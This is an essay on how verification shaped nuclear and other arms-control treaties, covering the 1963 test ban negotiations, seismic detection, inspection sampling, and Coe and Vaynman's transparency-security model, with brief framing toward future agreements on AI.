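# How verification shaped arms-control treaties, and what follows for agreements on AI

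## What it means to verify an arms-control agreement

Early in 1963, according to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, the Soviet Union offered two or three inspections a year of suspicious tremors on its territory, and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number. The treaty they concluded with Britain that summer banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but it still allowed underground tests, which the inspectors would have looked for.

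Arms control means limiting weapons by agreement, usually between states that still distrust each other. A party that keeps its side while its rival cheats may end up worse off than if it had never signed, so negotiators ask early how each side would detect cheating. The answer often determines what the treaty forbids. *The politics of verification*, a 1985 chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), observes that until the American and Soviet missile talks began in 1969, the two countries reached only agreements that they could easily check from outside or for which checking seemed not to matter.

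### Monitoring, verification, compliance and enforcement

Monitoring means collecting information about what a state is doing, with or without its help. Verification means judging, from that information and other evidence, whether the state is keeping the agreement. Compliance means that the state's conduct actually matches its obligations. Enforcement is whatever the other parties do about a breach.

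*Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf 2011), a report for the US Congress, describes verification as a sequence. It begins with the treaty's wording, which defines what the parties may and may not do. Satellites and inspectors gather data, and analysts sort it and compare sources. Political leaders then decide whether the evidence amounts to a violation. If they think it does, they choose a response, from a private query to leaving the treaty.

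Whether a treaty can be verified depends heavily on its wording. In the 2002 Moscow Treaty, the United States and Russia each promised to have no more than 2,200 long-range nuclear warheads deployed on the last day of 2012, but they never agreed on which warheads counted as deployed. Each side declared its own number. Woolf concludes that they could not have verified the treaty even with the data inspectors were still collecting under an older agreement.

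The political judgement can also remain in dispute when the facts are clear. A 1987 treaty required the Soviet Union to eliminate its SS-23 missiles. In 1990, East Germany announced that it was getting rid of its own SS-23s, and the United States learned for the first time that there were SS-23s there and in Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia (The Foreign Service Journal, 2009). Because none of the three countries had joined the treaty, it was debatable whether the Soviet Union had violated it.

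Under the American treaties with Moscow, each government made that judgement for itself. According to UNIDIR (2019), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, the treaties set up commissions where the two sides could raise questions, but no independent body to collect data, settle disputes or enforce the terms. The Carnegie Endowment (2010), a Washington think-tank, accepts that verification has historically worked much better than enforcement. Weak enforcement can also affect verification, because a government with no good response to a violation has a reason to overlook it. In the talk *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing*, Ford (2011), a former US verification official, cites the Allied inspectors who ignored German breaches of the Versailles treaty between the wars because their governments had no intention of acting. He also recalls that President Clinton admitted in 1998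 that automatic sanctions laws put pressure on the executive to "fudge an evaluation of the facts".

### Where the evidence comes from

The least intrusive way to verify an agreement is to watch from outside. Diplomats call a state's own satellites, seismometers, radars and other remote sensors its "national technical means". SIPRI points out that the treaties rely on this phrase but never define it. *SALT II* (1979), a paper from Ohio State University's Mershon Center, reports that cameras on the newest American satellites at the time could approach a resolution of six inches to a foot from 100 miles up. Infrared sensors worked at night, though their images were about ten times coarser, and radar worked through cloud. Such instruments are good at counting large objects outdoors, such as missile silos and submarines in a construction yard, but much worse at identifying what is under a roof.

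A treaty can include rules that make it easier to verify. The 1972 missile agreements prohibited each side from interfering with the other's sensors or hiding weapons from them. Later treaties required the parties to keep certain weapons at named places, so an observer who spots one of them anywhere else has found a breach without having to count the rest.

The next route is declarations, in which a state reports how many of the limited items it has, of what type, and where. A declaration proves nothing by itself, but it gives the other side specific claims to check through routine inspections. Under START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, inspectors could arrive at short notice, pick a deployed missile at random and check that it carried no more warheads than the number declared for it. Because the inspected side could not know which missile to prepare, a few visits could serve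 as a check on a large force.

In a challenge inspection, a party demands at short notice to inspect a suspect site, whether or not the inspected state has declared it. The suspicion may come from a satellite picture, but it often comes from people, such as spies, defectors, employees, or another government passing on a tip. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, depends on voluntary tips from national intelligence services when it looks for secret facilities. The SS-23 missiles in Eastern Europe became known through a public announcement.

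An inspector checks a declared site by comparing a report with what is there, but a search for undeclared sites has no list to start from and no obvious point at which to stop. Baker's review of the nuclear record shows that the IAEA's earlier system, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a weapon in spite of inspections, though every programme the system missed was discovered or abandoned before it produced one. The strongest systems that followed, for nuclear material, missiles and tests, have no known major failures.

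The known violations may not be all of them, because a violation that nobody found would not be in the record. An American sceptic put it this way: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden". SIPRI quotes the sentence and dismisses it as a tautology. It is one, but it also describes a real limit, because a single illegal missile can prove a breach, while no number of clean inspections can prove that there is nothing left to find.

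### Missed violations and false alarms

A monitoring system can miss a violation or raise a false alarm, and with a given set of instruments, reducing one error increases the other. SIPRI discusses a scheme that illustrates this trade-off. A state moves a limited number of missile launchers among a much larger number of shelters, and occasionally opens some shelters, chosen at random, so that the other side can inspect them by satellite.

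In a hypothetical case, the treaty allows 100 launchers, and the state has 1,000 shelters and opens 50 of them. An honest state with all 100 launchers will reveal five on average, but the number will vary by chance and might be four one time and eight another. The monitoring side has to decide how many launchers it must see before it accuses the state of cheating.

| Launchers actually present | Average number seen | Chance of seeing 6 or more | Chance of seeing 10 or more |
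|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (legal) | 5 | 38% | 2% |
| 120 | 6 | 57% | 7% |
| 300 | 15 | over 99% | 96% |

If the watchers protest whenever they see six or more launchers, they catch the state with 20 extra a little more than half the time, but they wrongly accuse an honest state in 38 checks out of 100. If they wait until they see ten, they rarely accuse an honest state, but they also rarely catch the one with 20 extra. Either rule catches a state with 200 extra. The detection threshold, the smallest violation that a system can reliably detect, therefore lies somewhere between 20 and 200 extra launchers. To lower it, the watchers must either inspect more shelters, which is more intrusive, or accept more false alarms.

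Statistics cannot determine how likely detection has to be. SIPRI notes that a cautious verifier might insist on a 90 per cent chance of catching a secret nuclear test, while a 30 per cent chance might be enough to deter a potential cheat. The Mershon Center paper judges verification by deterrence, calling it adequate when timely discovery is likely enough to discourage a significant violation. It argues that the risk of discovery accumulates, because a secret new missile has to pass through development, testing, production and deployment. If each stage carries even a 50 per cent risk of discovery, the chance of getting through all four undetected is about 6 per cent (0.5⁴). This calculation assumes that the stages are independent. A state that has hidden its development work is probably also good at hiding tests, so the true chance of escape would be higher, though still well below one half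 if testing and deployment are as visible as the paper maintains.

### The American test of effective verification

No treaty is completely verifiable, as Woolf says, and the United States has long asked only that it be able to detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. The idea goes back at least to July 1969, when Nixon, in *Letter From President Nixon*, told Gerard Smith, his negotiator for the missile talks, that he would accept limits on American forces only if he was sure of detecting Soviet cheating "in sufficient time to protect our security interests". Nixon conceded that this assurance might fall short of 100 per cent, but the margin of uncertainty had to be one he judged reasonable.

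That seems to be the first official statement of the test, although the letter contains neither of the labels officials later used for it. In the 1970s they called it "adequate" verification, and Congress wrote the phrase into law in 1977. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, defended the standard with what he called a double bind: cheating small enough to escape notice would not be worth the political risk, and cheating large enough to matter would be detected in time. The launcher table shows the same pattern. One senator was unpersuaded, and suggested that Mrs Brown might be a little suspicious if her husband told her he had been "adequately faithful".

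The Reagan administration preferred the word "effective". *FMCT Verification* (Ford 2009) quotes the definition that negotiator Paul Nitze gave in the 1980s: the United States must detect any militarily significant breach "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit". James Baker, secretary of state under the next president, added that the country must also be able to detect patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate danger. As worded, this standard is stricter than the 1970s version, but Woolf finds that the two sounded much the same when officials were defending a treaty before the Senate.

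The test depends on more than sensors, because what counts as "in time to respond" depends on the responding side's own arsenal. New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads until it expired in February 2026. Gottemoeller (2010), in *Congressional Testimony on the New START Treaty*, argued that the treaty was effectively verifiable, partly because even large-scale Russian cheating would leave American submarines and bombers able to retaliate. She also asked senators not to confuse the State Department's judgment on the treaty with the intelligence agencies' confidence in their monitoring. The Senate usually gets both. The U.S. Code's *Verification of compliance* requires the secretary of state to report how far each agreement can be verified, and The Foreign Service Journal describes a separate monitoring assessment from the intelligence community.

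How much cheating a verifier can safely miss also depends on the size of the permitted arsenal. Ford argued in his 2011 talk that when each side had 30,000 warheads, a verifier could miss a good many without upsetting the balance, but in a world that had banned nuclear weapons, a handful would be decisive. Even with large arsenals, a margin that makes military sense can be hard to defend in public. SIPRI describes a proposal to end the production of nuclear explosive material that would have accepted a monitoring system unable to reliably detect secret output of up to one per cent of the American stockpile a year. That is enough for at least 1,000 bombs, and Brown thought a president who called such monitoring adequate would end up on the front page of the *New York Times*.

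### Safeguards, and checks between rivals

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, with James McKeon, 2026) distinguishes two traditions of nuclear verification. In the first, the IAEA uses measurements and inspections, known as safeguards, to check whether a civilian nuclear programme really is civilian. Safeguards are meant to detect in good time if a state diverts enough material to matter for a weapon. Panda and McKeon call this intra-state verification because it concerns activity inside one country's energy industry. In the second tradition, inter-state verification, rivals agree on limits and check each other. The methods vary by agreement. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty allowed very intrusive inspections, while the network that monitors for nuclear tests works entirely at a distance.

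Nuclear safeguards and U.S.-Soviet arms control rest on different bargains. Most states under safeguards have promised to have no nuclear weapons at all, and they answer to an international agency. The United States and the Soviet Union kept thousands of weapons, opened their bases to each other on equal terms, and judged the results themselves. States may accept a method under one bargain and reject it under the other. Panda and McKeon write that the main obstacles in both cases have been political, though the available technology has also set limits.

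They add that people who write about AI tend to shift from one tradition to the other. Proposals in that field also use their own terms. An AI model is a computer program that produces text, images or actions in response to input. Developers make one through training, an automated process that gradually adjusts a very large set of numbers to make the model better at its task. Those numbers are the model's weights, and anyone who holds them can copy them like any other file. Compute means both the processing needed to train or run a model and the chips that do it. Alignment means that a model reliably pursues what its developers or users intend, including when nobody is testing it.

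Negotiators have fitted treaties to the available checks in several ways. They can forbid only what they are able to detect, as the 1963 test ban did, and extend the ban as instruments improve. They can ban a whole class of weapons without checks, as the 1972 convention on biological weapons did. If they cannot count what they want to limit, they can limit a countable substitute, such as missile silos instead of warheads. Or they can send inspectors through an entire industry, as under the treaties on nuclear material and chemical weapons. This last approach places the greatest burden on the inspected states, including those that comply.

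## Why states that would comply still refuse inspectors

Inspections can reveal more than whether a state is complying with a treaty. An inspector who visits a missile factory to check that it no longer makes a banned model will also see the models it may still make, and can work out where a bomb would do the most damage. A government that fully intends to keep the treaty may refuse inspectors for that reason, but its rival will see the refusal as a sign of cheating.

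Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem has prevented a large share of the agreements that states might have made. They start with the waste in arming. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and rivals who cut back together could keep the same balance of power for less. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections can remove the fear of cheating, which is the usual explanation for why rivals don't cut back, so what needs explaining is why states refuse to be inspected.

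### The model

In the model, two states bargain over a prize worth 1 in every period. State A does the monitoring, and state B might arm. Each period, A either offers B a share or takes a costly step that ends the bargaining, such as an attack or its own arms build-up. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it then decides, out of A's sight, whether to pay for an attempt at a new weapon. If an attempt succeeds, it becomes public at once, and A has to offer B more from then on. If it fails, A may receive a signal that B tried, and the signal is more likely if B is open to monitoring.

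The model leaves out false alarms. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest number would not change their results, but more false alarms make a deal harder to sustain, because A will sometimes punish B when B has complied.

Under a deal, B does not arm, A makes it better offers in return, and A withdraws them if it catches B cheating. This can work without inspectors if

δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W−V]

- δ is the weight a state gives to the next period's gains compared with this period's, usually a little below 1.
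- λ is the chance that one period of secret effort produces the weapon.
- τ is the chance that A notices an attempt that has failed.
- S is what the two states together save by keeping the deal instead of falling back on an arms race or war.
- k is what one period's effort costs B.
- W is what B could expect from a conflict once it had the weapon, and V is what it gets if A catches it and ends the deal.

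The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat, which is the gain from having the weapon multiplied by the chance of getting it, minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is what B puts at risk. A can offer B at most the whole saving, S, as a reward, because A would be better off ending the deal if it had to offer more. B loses the reward if the weapon appears or if A detects the attempt, and the term in square brackets is the chance that either happens.

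With the invented values δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, k = 0.2, S = 1 and W−V = 6, the temptation is −0.2 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.37. The amount at risk is 0.95 × (0.1 + 0.9τ), or 0.095 + 0.855τ. B will comply if τ is at least 0.275/0.855, or about 0.32. At that level of monitoring, a state that kept cheating would have about a one-in-four chance of getting its weapon before A caught it, which is too low to justify risking the reward.

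| Invented case | Detection chance needed (τ) |
|---|---|
| As above | 0.32 |
| B is twice as likely to succeed in each period (λ = 0.2) | 0.99 |
| The weapon is worth half as much to B (W−V = 3) | 0 |
| The deal saves twice as much (S = 2) | 0.11 |

If B can arm quickly, A needs to be almost certain of catching it. If the weapon matters little, B has no reason to cheat even when A sees nothing. Coe and Vaynman likewise conclude for real weapons that a state skilled in nuclear technology needs closer watching than a beginner, and that a total ban leaves less room for error than a limit, as Ford also argued.

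When satellites and spies cannot provide a high enough τ, B can raise it by admitting inspectors. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspectors learned only whether B was arming, some level of inspection short of perfect would always support a deal, however great the temptation. B gains from the deal, so it would have no reason to keep inspectors out.

Real inspectors learn other things, some of which would help A in a war or an arms race. A deal with inspectors therefore has to pass two tests. One is the condition above, with the higher τ, and with S and V adjusted for any harm that A could now do to B. The other is

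1 + δW<sub>A</sub> − k + δ[λW + (1−λ)V] ≤ 1/(1−δ)

where W<sub>A</sub> is what A could expect from a conflict that it started while B was open to inspection, and V is what B gets without a deal. The right-hand side is the value of the whole prize over all periods. The left-hand side adds up what each state could get by walking out: A could attack or out-arm B using what its inspectors had learned, and B could expel them and start arming. The 1 is the current period's prize, which the two have already divided. If the total is more than the prize is worth, no way of sharing it will keep both of them in the deal.

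In the invented case, the prize is worth 1/(1−0.95) = 20. Suppose that without a deal A gets 11 and B gets 8, with 1 lost in the conflict, and that the weapon would raise B's value to 14. The second test then limits W<sub>A</sub> to about 11.6. If inspections raised A's prospects in a conflict from 11 to 12, they would rule out a deal even if they detected every attempt. Shallower inspections might reveal less but might also detect too little to deter B. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. When it is severe, any inspections that reveal enough to satisfy A would also make B too vulnerable.

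How much an inspection reveals depends partly on the weapon, because inspectors have to search more thoroughly for something small that a state can make quickly at many sites. It also depends on what else is at those sites and how much the state normally keeps secret. Inspectors would learn little new from a few civilian plants in a country with a free press, but they might learn a great deal from a military base in a closed dictatorship.

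### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Between the Gulf War of 1991 and the invasion of 2003, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996, planning to restart them once sanctions ended, but it still obstructed inspections. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, explain that inspections could also expose how Saddam Hussein was protected. His presidential palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The security office that had concealed the weapons programmes also guarded him personally. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites connected with his security. Washington was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving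 in to the inspectors would endanger the regime.

The tapes are unusually direct evidence of motive, but the case fits the model imperfectly. In the model, both sides know how much an inspection would expose, but senior American officials mostly did not know this about Iraq and took its obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman also conclude that there would have been no war without the trade-off, which is harder to accept because the American government was already trying to remove Saddam and might not have been satisfied even if it had known Iraq had no hidden weapons.

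Between the world wars, the great powers limited their navies but not their armies or air forces. The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 capped the size, guns and total tonnage of capital ships (the largest warships) but did not provide for inspections. Shipyards took years to build a battleship, usually in the open, where spies and reporters could follow the work. Spies could miss a small excess in tonnage, but the British Admiralty thought a large one would soon be discovered. The limits restrained naval competition until the mid-1930s.

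Coe and Vaynman treat these treaties as limits on large warships. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point out that the treaties also restricted the design and size of destroyers, submarines and auxiliary ships. Size was therefore only part of the explanation. Warships' heavy guns and armour also made them hard to pass off as merchant ships.

Preparations on land and in the air were much easier to disguise. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly, and a factory could switch from airliners to bombers. France insisted on inspections, but Britain refused them because it feared revealing how weak it was. The Admiralty wrote in 1932 that some stocks had fallen to a "dangerously low level", which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. Ministers also feared that France, once it saw the "bareness of the cupboard", would stop believing Britain's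 promise to defend it against Germany. American officials worried that inspections would teach Japan too much about American defences in the Philippines.

In the appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman consider a simpler explanation, that governments limited the weapons they regarded as offensive, and find little support for it in the conference records. Their claim that inspections could have verified limits on armies and air forces is weaker. They base this on the Allied inspections of defeated Germany, which British and French officials believed had worked. But Vaynman and Volpe report that the inspectors struggled to tell military from civilian machinery in a country with 7,000 factories, and that one firm made artillery under cover of railway work. Even if Britain had agreed to inspections, they might not have detected enough violations.

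During the Cold War, officials discussed the trade-off openly. CIA analysts wrote in 1951 that the more thorough the inspection, "the greater would be the risk of sensitive disclosures by the US". Coe and Vaynman found that American negotiators, confident that Moscow would refuse, sometimes proposed inspections they would not have considered safe at home. When Moscow became willing to accept inspections during the 1980s talks on intermediate-range missiles, Washington dropped its demand for access "anytime, anywhere", and the two sides settled on something narrower in 1987. The American retreat is good evidence that the security risk was real and not just a Soviet excuse.

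Other parts of the Cold War record can be explained in more than one way. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but the superpowers agreed to a similar limit in 1972. Jane Vaynman has co-written two explanations. With Coe, she credits better satellites. With Volpe, she credits a change in the rockets, because military missiles had moved into silos and no longer looked like space launchers. The freeze would also have left the Soviet Union with fewer missiles than the United States, which was reason enough to reject it. Not every dispute was about how intrusive inspections would be. According to SIPRI's *Verification*, the first important American–Soviet argument over disarmament, about a 1946 plan for an international atomic authority, concerned how the controls would relate to the elimination of nuclear weapons.

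Coe and Vaynman had no independent measure of the trade-off, so they judged how severe it was from what officials believed at the time. This makes the theory hard to refute, because beliefs can change along with the politics. They note that arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The stakes in those settings were therefore high, but because Coe and Vaynman chose them, we can't infer how often the trade-off was decisive elsewhere.

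### Which technologies are hard to inspect

Vaynman and Volpe studied the same question across a much wider range of weapons. Almost every military technology has some civilian use, and they scored each one as high or low on two dimensions. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the military use from the civilian one. It depends on physical appearance, how much the two uses share in development, where and how their owners deploy them, and how fast one can be converted to the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need more access when distinguishability is low, and the same access reveals more when integration is high.

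They listed 24 technologies and divided five of them into two periods, because their characteristics had changed. That produced 29 episodes in four zones.

| Zone | Episodes | Expected result | Support for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, narrow use | 2, including long-range rockets after 1970 | Few technical obstacles to agreement | 2 strong |
| Hard to distinguish, narrow use | 6, including nuclear technology | Intrusive inspection of a limited set of activities | 4 strong, 2 neutral |
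| Easy to distinguish, wide use | 16, including warships and aircraft | Reliance on intelligence or restricted inspections | 13 strong, 3 neutral |
| Hard to distinguish, wide use | 5, including cyber weapons | No workable agreement | 4 strong, 1 moderate |

They call the last zone the "dead zone" and expect AI to fall into it. The moderate result in that zone is the ban on biological weapons, which states signed without any means of verifying it.

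Space technology moved into the dead zone during the 1970s. Early satellites did few things, and American intelligence could usually tell what a Soviet one was for, so the 1967 treaty that banned nuclear weapons in orbit had no verification provisions. Later spacecraft could approach a satellite to repair it or to sabotage it. In 1978 and 1979, the superpowers held three unsuccessful rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, but had trouble finding a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. By then both armed forces depended on satellites, and a White House report in 1984 concluded that inspections might disclose enough to "create an unacceptable risk".

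Vaynman and Volpe wrote a case history for each technology in which they defined its boundaries, traced its development, scored its attributes, and then recorded what states had tried to negotiate. They checked their list of technologies against the texts of arms-control agreements from 1816 to 2010. They left out components and general-purpose technologies such as semiconductors and electricity. Most of these would have scored as hard to distinguish and widely used, and nobody had seriously tried to limit them, so including them would have inflated the theory's success.

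No episode counts against the theory, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because Vaynman and Volpe expect "modest" prospects in the two middle zones, which can fit both success and failure. The treaty on nuclear technology and the failure to limit early rockets are in the same zone, and both count as strong support. The scoring also relies on the judgement of researchers who know how each episode ended. Only two episodes are in the easiest zone, and both come largely from relations between the same two superpowers. The dataset can show that agreements tend to take the form the theory predicts, but not how much of the outcome was due to technology and how much to politics, and Vaynman and Volpe do not claim that it can.

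### Domestic politics and timing

Nancy Gallagher's book *The Politics of Verification* studies the long American and international argument over nuclear test bans. In her account, coalitions within and between governments, rather than technical evidence, slowly settle how much verification is "adequate". A 1993 article in *Science & Global Security* is harsher about the same dispute. It concludes that opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainties in American monitoring, and that the main obstacle was the unwillingness of several administrations to give up testing.

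Coe and Vaynman answer that hawks and doves were really disagreeing about two quantities in the model, the temptation to cheat and the chance of detection. If inspections carried no security risk, the two governments could adopt whatever level satisfied the most sceptical faction. This is a good reply to sceptics who sincerely doubt the monitoring, but not to people who want to keep the weapon, because no level of inspection will satisfy them. The model assumes that both states would gain from a deal, and a domestic faction may disagree. Gallagher's account better explains who decides what τ has to be, while the model explains why negotiators often cannot raise it to end the argument.

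Neither account does much to explain why agreements sometimes come suddenly after years of deadlock, since secrets and factories change slowly. Vaynman (2026), in *Enemies in Agreement*, attributes the timing to domestic upheaval, such as a new leader or public unrest, which makes a rival less sure of what it is facing. A state that is 90 per cent certain its adversary would cheat has no reason to negotiate. If upheaval lowers that certainty towards 50 per cent, the state may risk an agreement, but only with intensive monitoring. States that already trusted each other hedge against the new uncertainty by replacing an informal understanding with a written agreement that has light monitoring.

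Vaynman opens the book with the 1987 missile treaty. Reagan's advisers were arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate, while Gorbachev's were studying Reagan's political troubles at home. Vaynman's account adds uncertainty that the earlier model leaves out, since that model assumes both sides know how strong the temptation to cheat is. But leaders change and protests break out all the time, and Vaynman counts only about 225 arms-control agreements since 1713. Upheaval may persuade a government to seek an agreement, but the government still has to find a form of inspection that both sides can tolerate.

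## The 1963 test ban: forbidding only the explosions that could be detected from outside

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union spent almost five years looking for a form of inspection that would let them ban all nuclear tests, but never found one. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which they signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963, required no inspectors because each side believed it could detect the forbidden explosions from outside the other's territory.

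Public alarm about fallout, the radioactive material that drifts down after an explosion, was a major reason the talks began. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini atoll in the Pacific exploded with the force of about 15 million tons of TNT, almost twice what its designers had expected. The Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* reports that the fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and people on a nearby atoll. Radioactive rain from a Soviet test later fell on Japan. In 1955 the Soviet Union included an end to testing in its disarmament proposals, but nobody yet knew whether a ban could be checked.

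### What each kind of explosion gives off

An explosion in the air sends out a pressure wave, a radio pulse and a cloud of radioactive debris, which the wind can carry over a border within days. In 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to estimate how far such signals travel. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, a CIA account of the meeting, gives their conclusions. A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons.

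| Place of explosion | Signals | Estimated reach | Natural events that look similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air | Pressure wave, debris, radio pulse | Debris from one kiloton, up to 10 km high, reaches ground posts 2,000–3,000 km apart | Meteors and volcanoes; lightning for the radio pulse |
| Ocean | Sound in the water | 10,000 km, even for small explosions | Undersea disturbances |
| Space | Gamma rays, neutrons, light | Hundreds of thousands of km, for detectors on satellites (theory only) | Cosmic radiation |
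| Deep underground | Seismic waves | One kiloton identifiable only in unusually good conditions, within 1,000 km | Earthquakes |

Debris was the best evidence, because a laboratory could confirm from a sample that the explosion was nuclear. Aircraft could collect it two to five days after a test, and ground posts within about three weeks. An explosion deep underground traps its debris in a small volume of rock, so only the seismic waves get out.

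Seismologists could sometimes identify an earthquake from the first ground movement its seismic waves produced. An explosion pushes outward in every direction. In an earthquake, two masses of rock slip past each other, so the ground first moves away from the source in some directions and towards it in others. A clear first movement towards the source therefore rules out an explosion. The method fails when the signal is so weak that background noise hides the first movement. The experts wanted at least five well-placed stations to receive a strong signal from each event. Scoville notes that without a visit to the site, a government could always claim that a deep explosion, even a large one, had been an earthquake.

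### The Geneva network

The Conference of Experts met from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Its task was to establish whether a test ban could be checked, and the Western governments insisted on deciding later whether to have one. Politics still affected the science. Soviet scientists tended to make detection look easy, while Western scientists dwelt on the difficulties. For several weeks the Soviet delegation resisted the use of aircraft to collect debris, which Scoville attributes to fear of aerial spying. It eventually agreed to occasional flights over a country's territory in that country's own aircraft, with foreign observers on board.

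The need to detect underground tests determined the size of the network. The Western team first calculated that it would take about 650 stations to tell one-kiloton explosions from earthquakes worldwide. The Soviet team proposed 100, too few to give five clear recordings of such a small explosion. The two teams then agreed to design for explosions of five kilotons or more, for which the Western estimate fell to 160–170 stations and the Soviet estimate was 130. The Soviet side accepted the Western figure. The stations would be about 1,000 km apart in earthquake regions and further apart elsewhere, each with about 30 specialists, and about ten ships would fill gaps at sea.

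The experts expected this network to identify at least 90 per cent of five-kiloton events. That would still leave between 20 and 100 earthquakes a year on the continents that could be mistaken for tests of about that size, according to their report, as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* Inspectors would have to visit the sites of those earthquakes and of a random selection of smaller events. They would look for fresh mine shafts, excavations and abandoned instruments, and might have to drill hundreds of feet to find radioactive rock.

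The report did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when an inspection was necessary (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified American documents). But it encouraged President Eisenhower enough that he offered the next day to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union did too. Formal negotiations began on 31 October.

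### New data, and a way to muffle a bomb

The experts had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, an American test in September 1957. The United States carried out several more in the autumn of 1958, and Air Force analysts concluded from the recordings that the Geneva report had been too optimistic. According to the National Academies, the smallest event that the network could identify as an earthquake was about twice as large as the experts had thought. The analysts also believed there were many more small earthquakes to sort through.

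Washington announced the findings in January 1959. The Soviet delegation called them a diversion and refused to reopen the technical questions. A week after the announcement, John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, told Eisenhower that Moscow would see the reversal as "a breach of faith".

The Soviet scientists were partly right. The Air Force had greatly overestimated how often small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union, and had classified the work so highly that the error went unnoticed for several years. Meanwhile, the figures reached President Eisenhower. In July 1959 his science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, told him that inspectors would need to visit about 1,715 events a year to have more than a negligible chance of catching a series of tests below five kilotons. Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests".

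Kistiakowsky also warned him about decoupling, the muffling of an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Edward Teller, director of the Livermore weapons laboratory and a leading opponent of a ban, had argued the previous summer that a tester could dampen the seismic signal. Carson Mark of Los Alamos disagreed. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation then worked out a theory in which a big enough cavity would weaken the signal a hundredfold or more. A government panel found no fault in the physics but thought the scheme hardly practical, since a ten-kiloton test would need a cavity of about a million cubic metres. Harold Brown, an adviser to the American delegation, reported in December 1959 that Soviet scientists accepted the theory in private but denied it in public sessions.

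More equipment could have made up for some of this loss. The Office of the Historian's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* describes a plan to put unmanned stations 170 km apart between the Geneva posts in earthquake regions. The stations would have greatly improved identification of one-kiloton events, but they would also have put far more foreign-designed equipment on Soviet soil.

### Proposals to ban only what could be checked

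John McCone headed the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme. In January 1959 he proposed banning tests in the atmosphere and leaving underground tests alone until someone had solved the verification problem. Dulles refused, because the Soviet Union could then break off the talks and blame the United States. By April Eisenhower had accepted a similar idea and offered a ban on atmospheric tests up to a height of 50 km, which later agreements could extend. Khrushchev rejected the offer and insisted on a complete ban.

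In February 1960 the Americans proposed dividing underground tests by size. Their new draft would have banned tests in the air and under water, tests in space as far out as detection was feasible, and underground tests that registered 4.75 or more on the Richter scale, which they estimated to correspond to 19 or 20 kilotons. They stated the limit as a seismic magnitude because bombs of equal power produce different signals in different kinds of rock, so a limit in kilotons would have led to arguments over the readings.

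The Soviet Union accepted the idea on condition that smaller tests also stopped while scientists from both sides worked on better detection. Eisenhower agreed to a temporary halt. The leaders planned to settle the length of the halt and the annual number of inspections at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory, and the summit collapsed.

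### Twenty inspections or three

The Americans based their number on sampling. In May 1960 senior officials decided to ask for visits to 20 per cent of the unidentified events above magnitude 4.75, or about 20 a year. A state might get away with one secret test under this system, but developing a weapon usually takes several. If inspectors visit a random fifth of about 100 unidentified events and always recognise a test, they have a 20 per cent chance of catching a single test and about an 89 per cent chance of catching at least one in a series of ten (1 − 0.8¹⁰). With three visits a year instead of 20, the chances fall to 3 and 26 per cent.

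The assumption that inspectors always recognise a test is optimistic, since Brown thought that an inspection had only a "very small" chance of success. But inspectors could improve their chances by using intelligence reports to pick the most suspicious events instead of choosing at random. Khrushchev argued in 1959 that even the possibility of a visit would have a "sobering effect" on a potential cheat.

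American documents record how the two positions changed:

| Date | American position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| May–July 1960 | 20 a year | 3 |
| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Early 1963 | 7, with private authority to accept 5 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | No number put forward | None |

Better data made the lower American figures for inspections easier to defend. In 1962 Project Vela, the American research programme on test detection, found fewer earthquakes in the Soviet Union that could be mistaken for explosions than the Air Force had estimated. If there were 40 suspicious events a year instead of 100, eight inspections would cover the same 20 per cent that had previously required twenty. Soviet officials concluded from the new data that inspections and international stations were unnecessary.

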